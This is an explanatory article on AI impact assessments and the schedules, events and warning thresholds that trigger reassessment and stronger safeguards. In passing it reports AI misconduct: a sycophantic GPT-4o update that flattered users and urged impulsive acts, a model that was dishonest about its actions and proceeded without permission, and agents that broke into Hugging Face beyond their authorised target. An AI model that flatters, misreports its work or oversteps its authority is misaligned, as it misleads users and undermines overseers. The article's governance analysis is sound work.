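# Regular impact assessments for AI systems and how a change in risk level triggers new safeguards

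## What an AI impact assessment is and where the practice comes from

An AI impact assessment is a structured, written judgement of the harms an AI system could cause, how likely and severe they are, and what the people responsible for the system will do about them. Government agencies write such assessments for software that helps decide who receives a benefit or a visa. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape its operators' control. Because an assessment describes a system as it stood on one date, organisations increasingly repeat it, and some tie the result to safeguards that become stricter as the risk rises.

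### Terms

Berrick (2024), in *AI Governance Behind the Scenes*, consulted more than 60 companies for the Future of Privacy Forum, a US non-profit, and found no common definition of an AI impact assessment. Some governments use "AI risk assessment" and "AI impact assessment" interchangeably, while others treat them as different. *AI assurance* (2023), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, distinguishes an impact assessment, which explores a system's good and bad effects, from a risk assessment, which looks only at the likelihood of harmful ones. In practice the two overlap so much that "impact assessment" can refer to both.

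Risk has two parts, the severity of a harm and its likelihood. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, but this can hide important differences. A one-in-ten chance of harming ten people and a one-in-a-million chance of harming a million people both come to one expected victim, yet few people would handle them the same way. Assessors therefore have good reason to consider severity separately, along with whether the damage could be undone. They also have to decide whose risk they mean. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that for a technology company the word may mean financial loss or a damaged reputation, while policymakers and the public are more likely to think of harm to people.

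A risk level is the category that an assessment assigns, such as Level I to IV, or "very low" to "high". A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as human review of each decision, restricted access, a filter against misuse, better security, or withdrawal of the system. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. A stated risk level means little unless the reader knows whether it describes the risk before or after safeguards. Berrick found that companies often struggle to tell whether they have reduced residual risk to an acceptable level, partly because they lack standard measures.

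An impact assessment is distinct from the activities that inform or check it, such as model evaluation and monitoring. A model evaluation tests what a model does under set conditions, such as how often it misreads a handwritten form or whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a web server. The result is evidence for an impact assessment but cannot replace one, since the harm also depends on who uses the model, for what purpose and with which safeguards. Monitoring is continuous observation of a system in use, through error counts, complaints or logs. It can show that something has changed, but someone must still judge how much the change matters.

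In an audit, someone independent of the work checks whether claims are true and whether people followed the rules. Those who build or run a system often write its impact assessment themselves, which is much of the reason for wanting an audit as well. The terms overlap, since some methods in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey use the name "algorithm audit" for work that others place inside a risk or impact assessment.

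### The assessment cycle

An organisation assesses the system, assigns a risk level, applies the safeguards for that level, monitors the system in use, and starts again with a new assessment on a set date or when something changes. Throughout, it keeps an assessment record, a set of dated, versioned documents that hold the evidence, reasoning and decisions.

Not every scheme has all of these parts. The Ada Lovelace Institute identified five common components: identifying risks, ranking them, planning mitigations, monitoring, and communicating the findings. According to Berrick, companies typically take four steps: they initiate the assessment, gather information about the model and system, weigh risks and benefits, and then choose and test ways to manage the risks. Berrick doesn't list monitoring after launch as a separate step, but did see a trend towards several assessments over a system's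 life.

Suppose a city housing office buys a program that sorts tenants' repair requests by urgency. Before switching it on, the staff work out who could be harmed. The program might rank a broken boiler as routine because the tenant described it in halting English, leaving a family without heating for some days. That harm is plausible, moderate and reversible, so the office assigns a fairly low risk level. The safeguards for that level are a notice to tenants and a telephone line to a person who can override the ranking. The office then counts overrides and complaints. A year later, a manager proposes closing the lowest-ranked requests automatically. Although the software is the same, a wrong ranking would now end a request instead of delaying it. The office reassesses the system and moves it up a level, which requires a member of staff to approve every closure. The office keeps both dated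 assessments on file so that anyone investigating a dispute later can see what it knew and when.

### Environmental and privacy precedents

The parts of this cycle came together slowly, from different fields. Environmental law supplied the written assessment and the duty to update it. Under the US Congress's *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (as amended to 2025), a federal agency must attach a "detailed statement" to any proposal for a major action that would significantly affect the environment. It was the first federal statute to take this approach, according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). In the original wording, the statement had to cover the action's environmental impact, its unavoidable harms, the alternatives, the relation between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any irreversible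 commitment of resources. The agency must also consult other expert agencies and make the statement public.

The act has no express rule for facts that emerge after the agency has finished its statement. The US Supreme Court filled this gap in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989). The Army Corps of Engineers had completed its statement on the Elk Creek Dam in Oregon in 1971 and a supplement in 1980, and the dam was about one-third complete when the Court decided the case. Four Oregon non-profits argued that two later documents, a memorandum by two state biologists and a soil survey, required the Corps to write a second supplement.

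The US Supreme Court agreed unanimously that such a duty can arise, since an agency should not stop considering environmental harm merely because a project has received its initial approval. But an agency that had to supplement its statement for every new fact would never decide anything, because each update would be out of date by the time of the decision. The Court therefore required a supplement only if major federal action remains to be taken and the new information shows that this action will affect the environment significantly, in a manner or to an extent that the agency has not already considered. The Corps won because it had studied the memorandum, hired two independent experts who found serious fault with the research behind it, and recorded its reasons. The justices held that courts should defer to that kind of expert judgement, but only after reviewing the record carefully.

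The rule on supplements that the justices cited no longer exists. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that wrote it, withdrew all its regulations under the act in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), having concluded that it may lack the authority to bind other agencies. Agencies now follow their own procedures. The justices had drawn the duty to supplement from the purpose of the act and used the regulation as support, so their reasoning may still hold without it. Congress has since limited how long an agency can reuse its analysis of a whole programme without re-evaluating it. Under the amendments that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reproduces, an agency may reuse the analysis for five years unless substantial new circumstances or information arise. After five years, it must re-evaluate the analysis before reusing it.

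Environmental review has a large gap as a model for AI because it prescribes no outcome. An agency that has honestly described a harm may still cause it. In *Marsh*, the justices also rejected the lower court's view that an impact statement must contain a complete mitigation plan. The act grades proposals, but the grade determines whether the agency writes a concise "environmental assessment" or a full impact statement and doesn't affect what protection follows.

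European privacy law made safeguards part of the assessment itself. Article 35 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. This includes systematic and extensive automated profiling that leads to legal or similarly significant effects for a person, which covers many AI systems. The organisation must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address them. Under Article 36, it must consult the regulator before starting if the assessment indicates that the risk would be high without mitigating measures.

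Article 35(11) requires an organisation, where necessary, to review whether its processing still matches the assessment, "at least when there is a change of the risk". An organisation that does not monitor the risk will not know when this duty applies, yet the clause does not describe any monitoring. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that it is also hard to say when an AI system has changed enough to need a new review, and so many schemes combine a test of significant change with a fixed review date.

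### Algorithmic impact assessments

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, written for the US research institute AI Now, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) applied these precedents to automated decisions by government. They took the environmental statement as a model because it gave the public and outside experts a say on a technical question before the agency committed itself. They considered data protection assessments too closed by comparison, because these were not published and had no built-in review by outside researchers.

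Their proposal has five elements. Agencies assess their existing and proposed systems for effects on fairness, justice and bias. They set up a process for outside researchers to track those effects over time. They also tell the public about systems and assessments before acquiring a system, and they invite comments. Finally, governments give people a way to challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use. Reisman and colleagues feared that without this last element, agencies would complete the assessment as a formality and then ignore it.

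Some details of the proposal address problems specific to software. The New Orleans police had received a data-analysis platform from the company Palantir for free, which made it less visible to the city council. Reisman and colleagues therefore wanted agencies to assess every system, however they acquired it. They also had to define "system" carefully, since too broad a definition would make an agency assess its spell-checker, while too narrow a definition might exclude the software that assigns children to schools. Their definition covers more than code, because bias can enter through how a judge reads a risk score as well as through how an engineer designed it.

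Reisman and colleagues also proposed renewing assessments on a regular schedule, for example every two years. An agency could make only a minimal update if neither the system nor its context had changed much, but each renewal would reopen the periods for comment and challenge. The proposal relied on publicity and legal challenge, rather than a scale of risk levels, to make agencies act on the findings.

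The scale of impact levels came from Canada. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), which took effect in April 2019, covers systems that make or recommend administrative decisions about the federal government's clients. The version printed in 2021 requires a department to complete an assessment before it puts such a system into production, apply the requirements for the resulting level, update the assessment when the system's functionality or scope changes, publish the final results, and monitor outcomes on a schedule. A scored questionnaire determines the level. Level I is for decisions with little or no impact, whose effects are usually brief and reversible, and Level IV is for decisions with very high impact, whose effects are often irreversible and perpetual. The directive sets the requirements for each level in advance. For example,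 the system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

One government directive thus covers the whole cycle, but its 2021 text does not clearly require an update when the people or data around a system change and the system itself stays the same. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them for systems at the immigration department. Departments answer the questionnaire about their own systems, and an official who oversees the process conceded that some assessments are better than others, though he thought the general standard had risen. For one immigration lawyer whom Kaye interviewed, the immigration department's assessments are still the main public source of information about software that affects his clients' lives.

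### Two families of assessment

All of these precedents led to assessments of systems that make or inform decisions about people. Newer assessments cover catastrophic risks from the most capable models: help with mass-casualty weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against their operators' wishes and can't be stopped. Frontier AI developers write most of these newer assessments themselves and publish some on a schedule, as Anthropic does with its risk reports.

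Both families follow the same cycle and have the same weakness, which is that the assessor usually has a stake in the answer. A department wants to use its new software, and a developer wants to put its model on the market. An organisation that assesses a decision system knows its own clients and procedures, but it has often bought the system from someone else and may know little about the model. Many of the companies Berrick consulted had trouble getting such information from suppliers. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, can test its model as much as it likes, but it has to guess what millions of users, or someone who steals the model, would do with it.

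The harms also differ, as does the evidence about them. A person wrongly refused a benefit can complain, and a department that handles thousands of claims can count its errors and compare them between groups. If its first estimate of the risk was wrong, it can find out and correct it, though only after some people have been harmed. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and waiting for one would be unacceptable. Developers therefore rely on model evaluations, expert judgement and reasoning about what an attacker would still lack with the model's help. This evidence is more indirect, and the safeguards have to be ready before the first catastrophe happens.

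Finally, the two kinds of assessment base the risk level on different things. For decision systems, the level depends mainly on the use, so the same model may be rated low when it sorts repair requests and high when it recommends deportations. For catastrophic risk, the level depends mainly on what the model can do and how well its developer guards it. A single model can therefore fall under both kinds of assessment, with its developer responsible for the dangers of its capabilities and a government department responsible for the decisions it uses the model to help make.

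## Why an AI system's risk changes after its first assessment

An impact assessment can go out of date in six ways. The developer may update the model. Someone may give the model more tools, permissions or computing time. The data it receives may come to differ from the test data. More people may use it, for new purposes or with less supervision. Some people may learn to defeat its safeguards. Finally, a better test may show that the first assessors misjudged the risk, which requires a response even if nothing else has changed.

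### Updates to the model

Companies that sell access to AI models often revise them. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, the model then used in its ChatGPT chatbot. It had also just withdrawn an update, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an unusually full account of what happened.

The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

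OpenAI assessed the update before release. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The company relied on the favourable test and trial results and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the sycophancy was clear, and on Monday the company began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. An assessment of ChatGPT that was accurate in mid-April would therefore have been wrong by the 25th and roughly right again by the end of the month. OpenAI concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and committed to treating problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release.

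In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the new version was less lazy than its predecessor but worse in two other respects: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

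An update can also lower risk, and the previous one apparently did. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and the new model in none. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and it tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards the model normally has, so residual risk probably fell by less than those figures suggest. Still, within a few months one update reduced a model's tendency to exceed its authority and the next brought some of it back, and nobody could have known the direction of either change without testing the new version.

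### Tools, permissions and computing time

A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds. A model with the same weights can do more or less depending on its scaffold, the software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and feeds back the results. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. Each model was run in three scaffolds: one that uses a simple loop of reasoning and acting, one that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that writes a full plan before carrying it out.

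On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points when Starace excluded attempts affected by a software fault, and by 14 points when those attempts counted as failures. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by only about 6 points. Among Anthropic's models, the most capable one gained the most from the elaborate scaffolds on the harder tasks, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. The simple loop also had different tools, which may explain part of the gap. This hardly matters to an assessor, since an operator can change either the scaffold or the tools without changing the model.

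Computing time has a similar effect on some tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six models with far larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, increasing it from 64,000 tokens to 5 million raised scores by 11.9 points. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. On a software engineering test and a medical one, the extra budget added about 0.3 points.

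The institute's hacking exercises matter more for catastrophic risk. All ten models that attempted them were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the scores don't show what an attacker with more money could achieve. The testers told the models whether each attempt had succeeded, which is realistic for hacking because an attacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally do more with large token budgets. A laboratory that keeps its test budget fixed may therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

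New permissions can make an AI system riskier even if its abilities stay the same. In the housing office example, the manager's proposal would have let the software close repair requests without changing how well it ranked them.

### Drift in the data

A system can also get worse when nobody changes it. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports on four AI systems in routine clinical use at a large healthcare organisation, followed for 18 to 24 months. Each made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions in that time. All four had met their acceptance criteria before launch, and nobody altered the models, their inputs, decision thresholds or purpose during the study.

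Kopanitsa tracked the system's ranking and calibration. AUROC measures ranking. It is the probability that the system gives a higher score to a random patient who goes on to have the outcome than to a random patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what actually happens. The ideal calibration slope is 1, and a lower slope means that the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71, if the system predicts that one patient's odds are ten times another's, they are actually about five times as high. The table gives each measure before launch, in the first six months of use, and after that.

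| What the system predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of a ward patient within 24 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

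In the deterioration and sepsis systems, calibration worsened well before ranking did. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC, which measures ranking, would have seen almost nothing wrong for six months. But staff often act when a patient's predicted risk crosses a threshold, so poor calibration changes which patients get attention even if the system still ranks them roughly correctly.

The decline was more closely associated with changes in the hospital's data than with changes in its patients. Laboratory values and nursing notes were more often missing or late at prediction time. For the deterioration system, the standardised association with calibration was −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.05 for patient demographics. Although these are correlations, they are useful because a hospital can detect a missing input immediately, while confirming a diagnosis may take up to eight weeks.

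This is one author's study of one organisation, with the systems anonymised, and Kopanitsa warns against assuming the losses would be the same size elsewhere. Kopanitsa also acknowledges that studies of this kind can count a useful warning as a false alarm. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient early and the treatment works, the predicted deterioration never happens. Some of the measured decline could therefore have occurred because the systems were helping.

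### More use, new purposes and less supervision

Growth in use alone can turn a tolerable error rate into a serious problem. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a teaching text on European data protection law, gives the example of a system whose accuracy is acceptable at a thousand inferences a day but would not be at a million. If one inference in ten thousand is wrong, the system makes one mistake every ten days at the lower volume, which one employee could find and correct, but a hundred mistakes a day at the higher volume.

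New purposes can make the same fault more harmful. Looking back on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Flattery that is a nuisance when someone wants help with a spreadsheet formula can be dangerous when someone in distress wants advice. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that tests before launch can't fully anticipate such uses, partly because people change their behaviour in response to the system.

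Users tend to supervise an AI system less as they gain confidence. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires the user to approve every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions turn on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. An assessment that listed approval of each action as a safeguard would be inaccurate for many sessions run by experienced users.

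The agent's longest turns also grew longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn duration rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. The figure then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and the new users were more cautious or had different work to do. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout.

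Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That interpretation is reasonable, but an interruption helps only if it comes before the damage. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For those actions, requiring approval beforehand is much safer than relying on a user to interrupt in time.

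### Weakening safeguards

People who want to misuse a system can keep trying after the assessors have finished, and they can tell each other what works. A filter that stopped every known method of attack on the day of the assessment may fail against a method that someone finds a month later. Privacy safeguards can also weaken. In another example from *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a hospital treats a set of medical images as anonymous until someone develops a technique for extracting personal data from them. The hospital has changed nothing, but it now holds identifiable records and needs to protect them as personal data.

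Safeguards can also improve after an assessment, which reduces residual risk if nothing else changes. OpenAI reports that it has strengthened its safeguards against cyber abuse with each launch since February 2026. They now combine refusals learned in training, automatic classifiers that look for abuse, and later detection and disruption of abusers. But each launch also brings a more capable model, so an assessor can't use OpenAI's record to work out how quickly an older safeguard becomes less effective. Because a safeguard's effectiveness can change, its tests need to be dated, as model tests do.

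### Better tests of an unchanged system

Hundreds of US hospitals have used a sepsis prediction model from the medical records company Epic. The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that when Wong and colleagues independently tested the original version, its AUROC was 0.63. The model caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. This was worse than earlier reports had suggested. The results gave any hospital that had relied on the earlier figures a reason to reconsider its safeguards, even though their publication did not make the model more dangerous.

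The second version of Epic's sepsis model seems to be better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The hospitals and methods differ from those in the earlier test, so the update may not explain all of the improvement, and the model still produced many false alerts. Even so, a hospital that had added extra checks because of the first version's record could reasonably ask whether it still needs all of them.

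The choice of figure matters, though, because the model scores each patient repeatedly during a stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the second version has an AUROC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counts as one case, but 0.62 when every prediction counts separately. The share of alerts that are correct drops from 14.5% to about 4%, so the number of false alarms for every correct one rises from about six to 24. The count by prediction is closer to what a nurse on the ward experiences, and nurses who see that many false alarms may stop responding. An assessment based only on hospital stays would miss much of that risk.

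The experiments on computing time also suggest that a first assessment can underestimate a model from the start. This happens if users can already give the model 10 million tokens but the test stops at 1 million. On the medical questions, however, McFadyen and colleagues' result suggests that assessors who use the usual small budget are not missing much, at least with that test set-up.

### Systems that nobody changes

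An operator might object that a frozen system, which nobody updates or extends, needs no reassessment, and some evidence supports this. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model that uses emergency triage data to predict which patients a hospital will admit. The researchers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017 and ran it unchanged through a simulation of the next six years. Its AUROC averaged 0.875 in the simulation, slightly higher than the 0.860 in training.

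The same model's forecasts of how many beds the hospital would need got much worse. The average daily error rose from 0.04 beds to 7.42, although the first figure understates the error because it comes from the data used to train the model. Performance fell mainly during the COVID-19 pandemic, between 2020 and 2022. The first assessment therefore stayed reliable if the hospital used the predictions to rank individual patients, but not if it used them to plan beds.

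Drift is common but not inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites work by Vela and colleagues, who found that performance deteriorated over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs from several fields. The article adds that this figure does not predict how many pathology tools will deteriorate.

Freezing a model prevents changes through updates, and fixing its tools, permissions and computing budget prevents changes through those. But the system's assessed risk can still change as data drifts, use grows or shifts, attackers learn, and tests improve. A frozen system can therefore go without regular full reassessments only if its inputs are stable, its purpose and group of users are fixed, and nobody has much reason to attack it. The first tests must also have been good enough, or the stakes low enough, that a better test would be unlikely to change the decision. A camera that sorts bolts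 by size in a closed factory under constant light might qualify. Someone should still check occasionally that these conditions hold, but that takes far less work than a full reassessment.

Many operators can't keep their systems unchanged because they depend on components that other companies control. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) compiled 43 requirements from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 practitioners about them. Based on the practitioners' comments, they added another requirement on external components and supply chains. The GPT-4o update shows why this matters. OpenAI had expected the changes to be subtle and did not announce them proactively, so an office whose staff consulted ChatGPT that weekend was using a different system without having chosen to change it.

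### How much can change between annual reviews

AI capability has recently advanced much too fast for yearly reviews to keep up. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

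Scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%, although people could solve all of its environments (*ARC-AGI-3*). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). It scored 100% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models.

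AI companies' own use of their systems has also changed quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact share is uncertain.

None of these figures measures risk directly. The two test results compare the best model at one date with a different, better model at a later date, so a model in service since 2025 has not improved by the same amount. A model that completes sixteen times as many freelance projects is not sixteen times as dangerous, since the harm also depends on its users and safeguards. The share of research that Claude leads is closer to a measure of exposure, because a mistake or deliberate sabotage in that work could carry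 over into the next model. But the danger also depends on how carefully people check the work, which the percentage does not measure.

Rapid gains in AI capabilities especially undermine low risk ratings based on a model's inability to carry out a dangerous task. Such a rating may not apply to the developer's next model, and it may stop being accurate for the old one once someone builds a better scaffold or pays for more computing time.

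## When to reassess: schedules, events and warning thresholds

An organisation that can't rely on its first assessment indefinitely needs triggers for repeating it. A trigger is a date, an event or a measured value at which someone must reassess a system or add safeguards.

### Dates, events and measured values

The simplest trigger is a date. Canada's directive has departments monitor outcomes on a schedule, and Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. A scheduled review happens even if nobody has noticed a problem, so it can catch slow changes such as drifting data or users who stop checking the output. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) compare ways of timing outside evaluators' reviews of AI developers, and much of their reasoning applies to developers' own reassessments. They point out that regular reviews also show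 whether anyone has fixed the faults found last time, and make it possible to compare results over the years.

A fixed review date is unrelated to when the risk changes. If a housing office reviews its software every January and the supplier replaces the model in February, the old assessment stays in force for eleven months. A predictable date also gives people time to tidy their records and behave well for the review.

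Event triggers prompt a reassessment after a sudden change. Charnock and colleagues' examples include a large gain in capability, more computing time or tools, a change to monitoring or permissions, a serious incident, and evidence that a safeguard has failed. The reassessment can be limited to the event. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved, without reviewing everything else the company does. But event triggers miss changes that happen without a recognisable event, and an incident prompts a review only after something has gone wrong.

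A warning threshold can catch gradual change between scheduled reviews. The housing office might reassess its software if staff override more than 5% of its rankings in a month. In the hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed, a rise in missing inputs could have prompted a review within days. But the threshold has to be set on the right measure. In those hospitals, a trigger based on ranking accuracy alone would have missed the early loss of calibration.

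The three triggers have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use them all. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests matching the trigger to the speed of change. It proposes examining governance and safety culture in depth at intervals, reviewing a system after a major release or serious incident, and using automated monitoring for things that can change at any time, such as a system's configuration.

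### How long evidence stays valid

An assessor can also ask how long each piece of evidence will stay valid, rather than when to redo the whole assessment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and want those findings to expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, turns this idea into a procedure. Every piece of evidence has a validity period, which ends on a set date or when something the evidence depends on changes, whichever comes first. The assessor records the exact configuration tested, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards, and notes how strongly the evidence depends on each part. When someone changes a part, the size of the change and the strength of the dependence determine what happens to the evidence. Srivastava proposes these defaults:

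| Size of the change | If the part is critical to the evidence | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means someone must rerun the test before anyone uses the evidence for a new decision. The evidence can still support an existing authorisation until a stated deadline. "Invalid" means the evidence supports nothing, and any claim that relied on it becomes unresolved.

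Srivastava illustrates the procedure with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Testers try 60 times to force through a refund above the permitted limit, and a check on the server blocks every attempt. This result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The evidence depends critically on the model, so a major model update makes it invalid. The same update requires retesting whether the agent can reveal one customer's data to another, but only reviewing the monitoring drill. The results of a separate drill on how quickly staff detect problems remain valid because they don't depend on the model.

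The authorisation to run a system must end by the time the first essential test result supporting it expires. If one result expires in March and another in June, the authorisation must end by March. Srivastava also suggests limiting authorisations to 90 days if the possible harm is serious and the safeguards or evidence are weak, and to a year in the least worrying cases.

Validity periods can save a lot of work, because a change to one part doesn't require redoing the whole assessment. They can also show that a safeguard needs testing even if nobody has changed it. Srivastava proposes scheduled drills in which testers deliberately cause a failure, since a monitor that has raised no alarm may be broken.

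The main difficulty is identifying the dependencies. A list drawn up beforehand might not have captured how the changes in OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update would interact. As a precaution, Srivastava requires a retest after any change larger than a patch if a record lists no dependencies. This is sensible, but it doesn't help when the list is wrong. Srivastava describes the intervals and the table as illustrative, and nobody has yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions or whether teams can maintain such detailed records at a reasonable cost.

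### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI combines dates, events and measured values to determine when to reassess a model. Developers can choose to follow the Code to comply with parts of the EU AI Act. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that developers who follow it comply with the act. The part on catastrophic and other large-scale risks applies to the most advanced models, and its full text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

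Measure 1.2 of that chapter sets up two levels of assessment, lighter and full. Developers run the lighter tests, which may be automated, at trigger points they have described and justified in advance. These points can be based on time, training or inference compute, stage of development, who has access, or the tools the model can use. Developers also monitor the model after release and track serious incidents. Depending on what they find, they broaden or deepen the assessment or carry out a full one.

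In a full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete the assessment before putting the model on the market and repeat it if later developments undermine the conclusions, though it doesn't have to redo the parts that still hold.

Two levels of testing are practical because a light test can be run far more often than a full assessment. For example, a developer might run an automated hacking test every time it doubles the training compute, and begin a full assessment once the score comes within 20 points of a dangerous value. However, the Code exempts the lighter tests from its quality standards for model evaluations, including the duty to draw out everything the model can do. A light test may therefore understate the danger and fail to trigger the full assessment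 that would have revealed it. A developer can reduce this risk by setting a low score as the trigger, though some full assessments will then be unnecessary.

The rules for repeating a full assessment are in Measure 7.6, which concerns the model report. In this document, the developer explains to the EU's AI Office why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It must also describe, in advance, the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

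1. One of the conditions that the developer described in advance has occurred.
2. The model's capabilities, its tendencies or the resources available to it have changed materially or will do so, for example through further training, new tools or more computing time.
3. People's use of the model, or its integration into other systems, has changed materially or will do so.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
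5. New developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate, or much better methods of evaluation have appeared.

The first example requires the developer to commit itself before it knows which answer will suit it. The fourth also covers other developers' products, so a break-in by one company's agents could oblige another company with a similar model to revisit its report. Weakening safeguards are not among the five examples, but they would surely count if the explanation depended on those safeguards. Under a separate rule, Measure 1.3, they are a reason to review the developer's overall safety framework, which the developer must review every 12 months anyway.

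A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated assessment must finish that assessment before releasing the change. If it discovers a problem with a model already in use, it only has to update the assessment "within a reasonable amount of time". This leaves the most urgent cases without a fixed deadline, though the flexibility is understandable because a new jailbreak and a flaw in a test may take very different amounts of work to investigate.

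The Code also requires a developer to send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models on the market at least every six months. The developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available resources have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if, for every risk the developer has identified, the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed.

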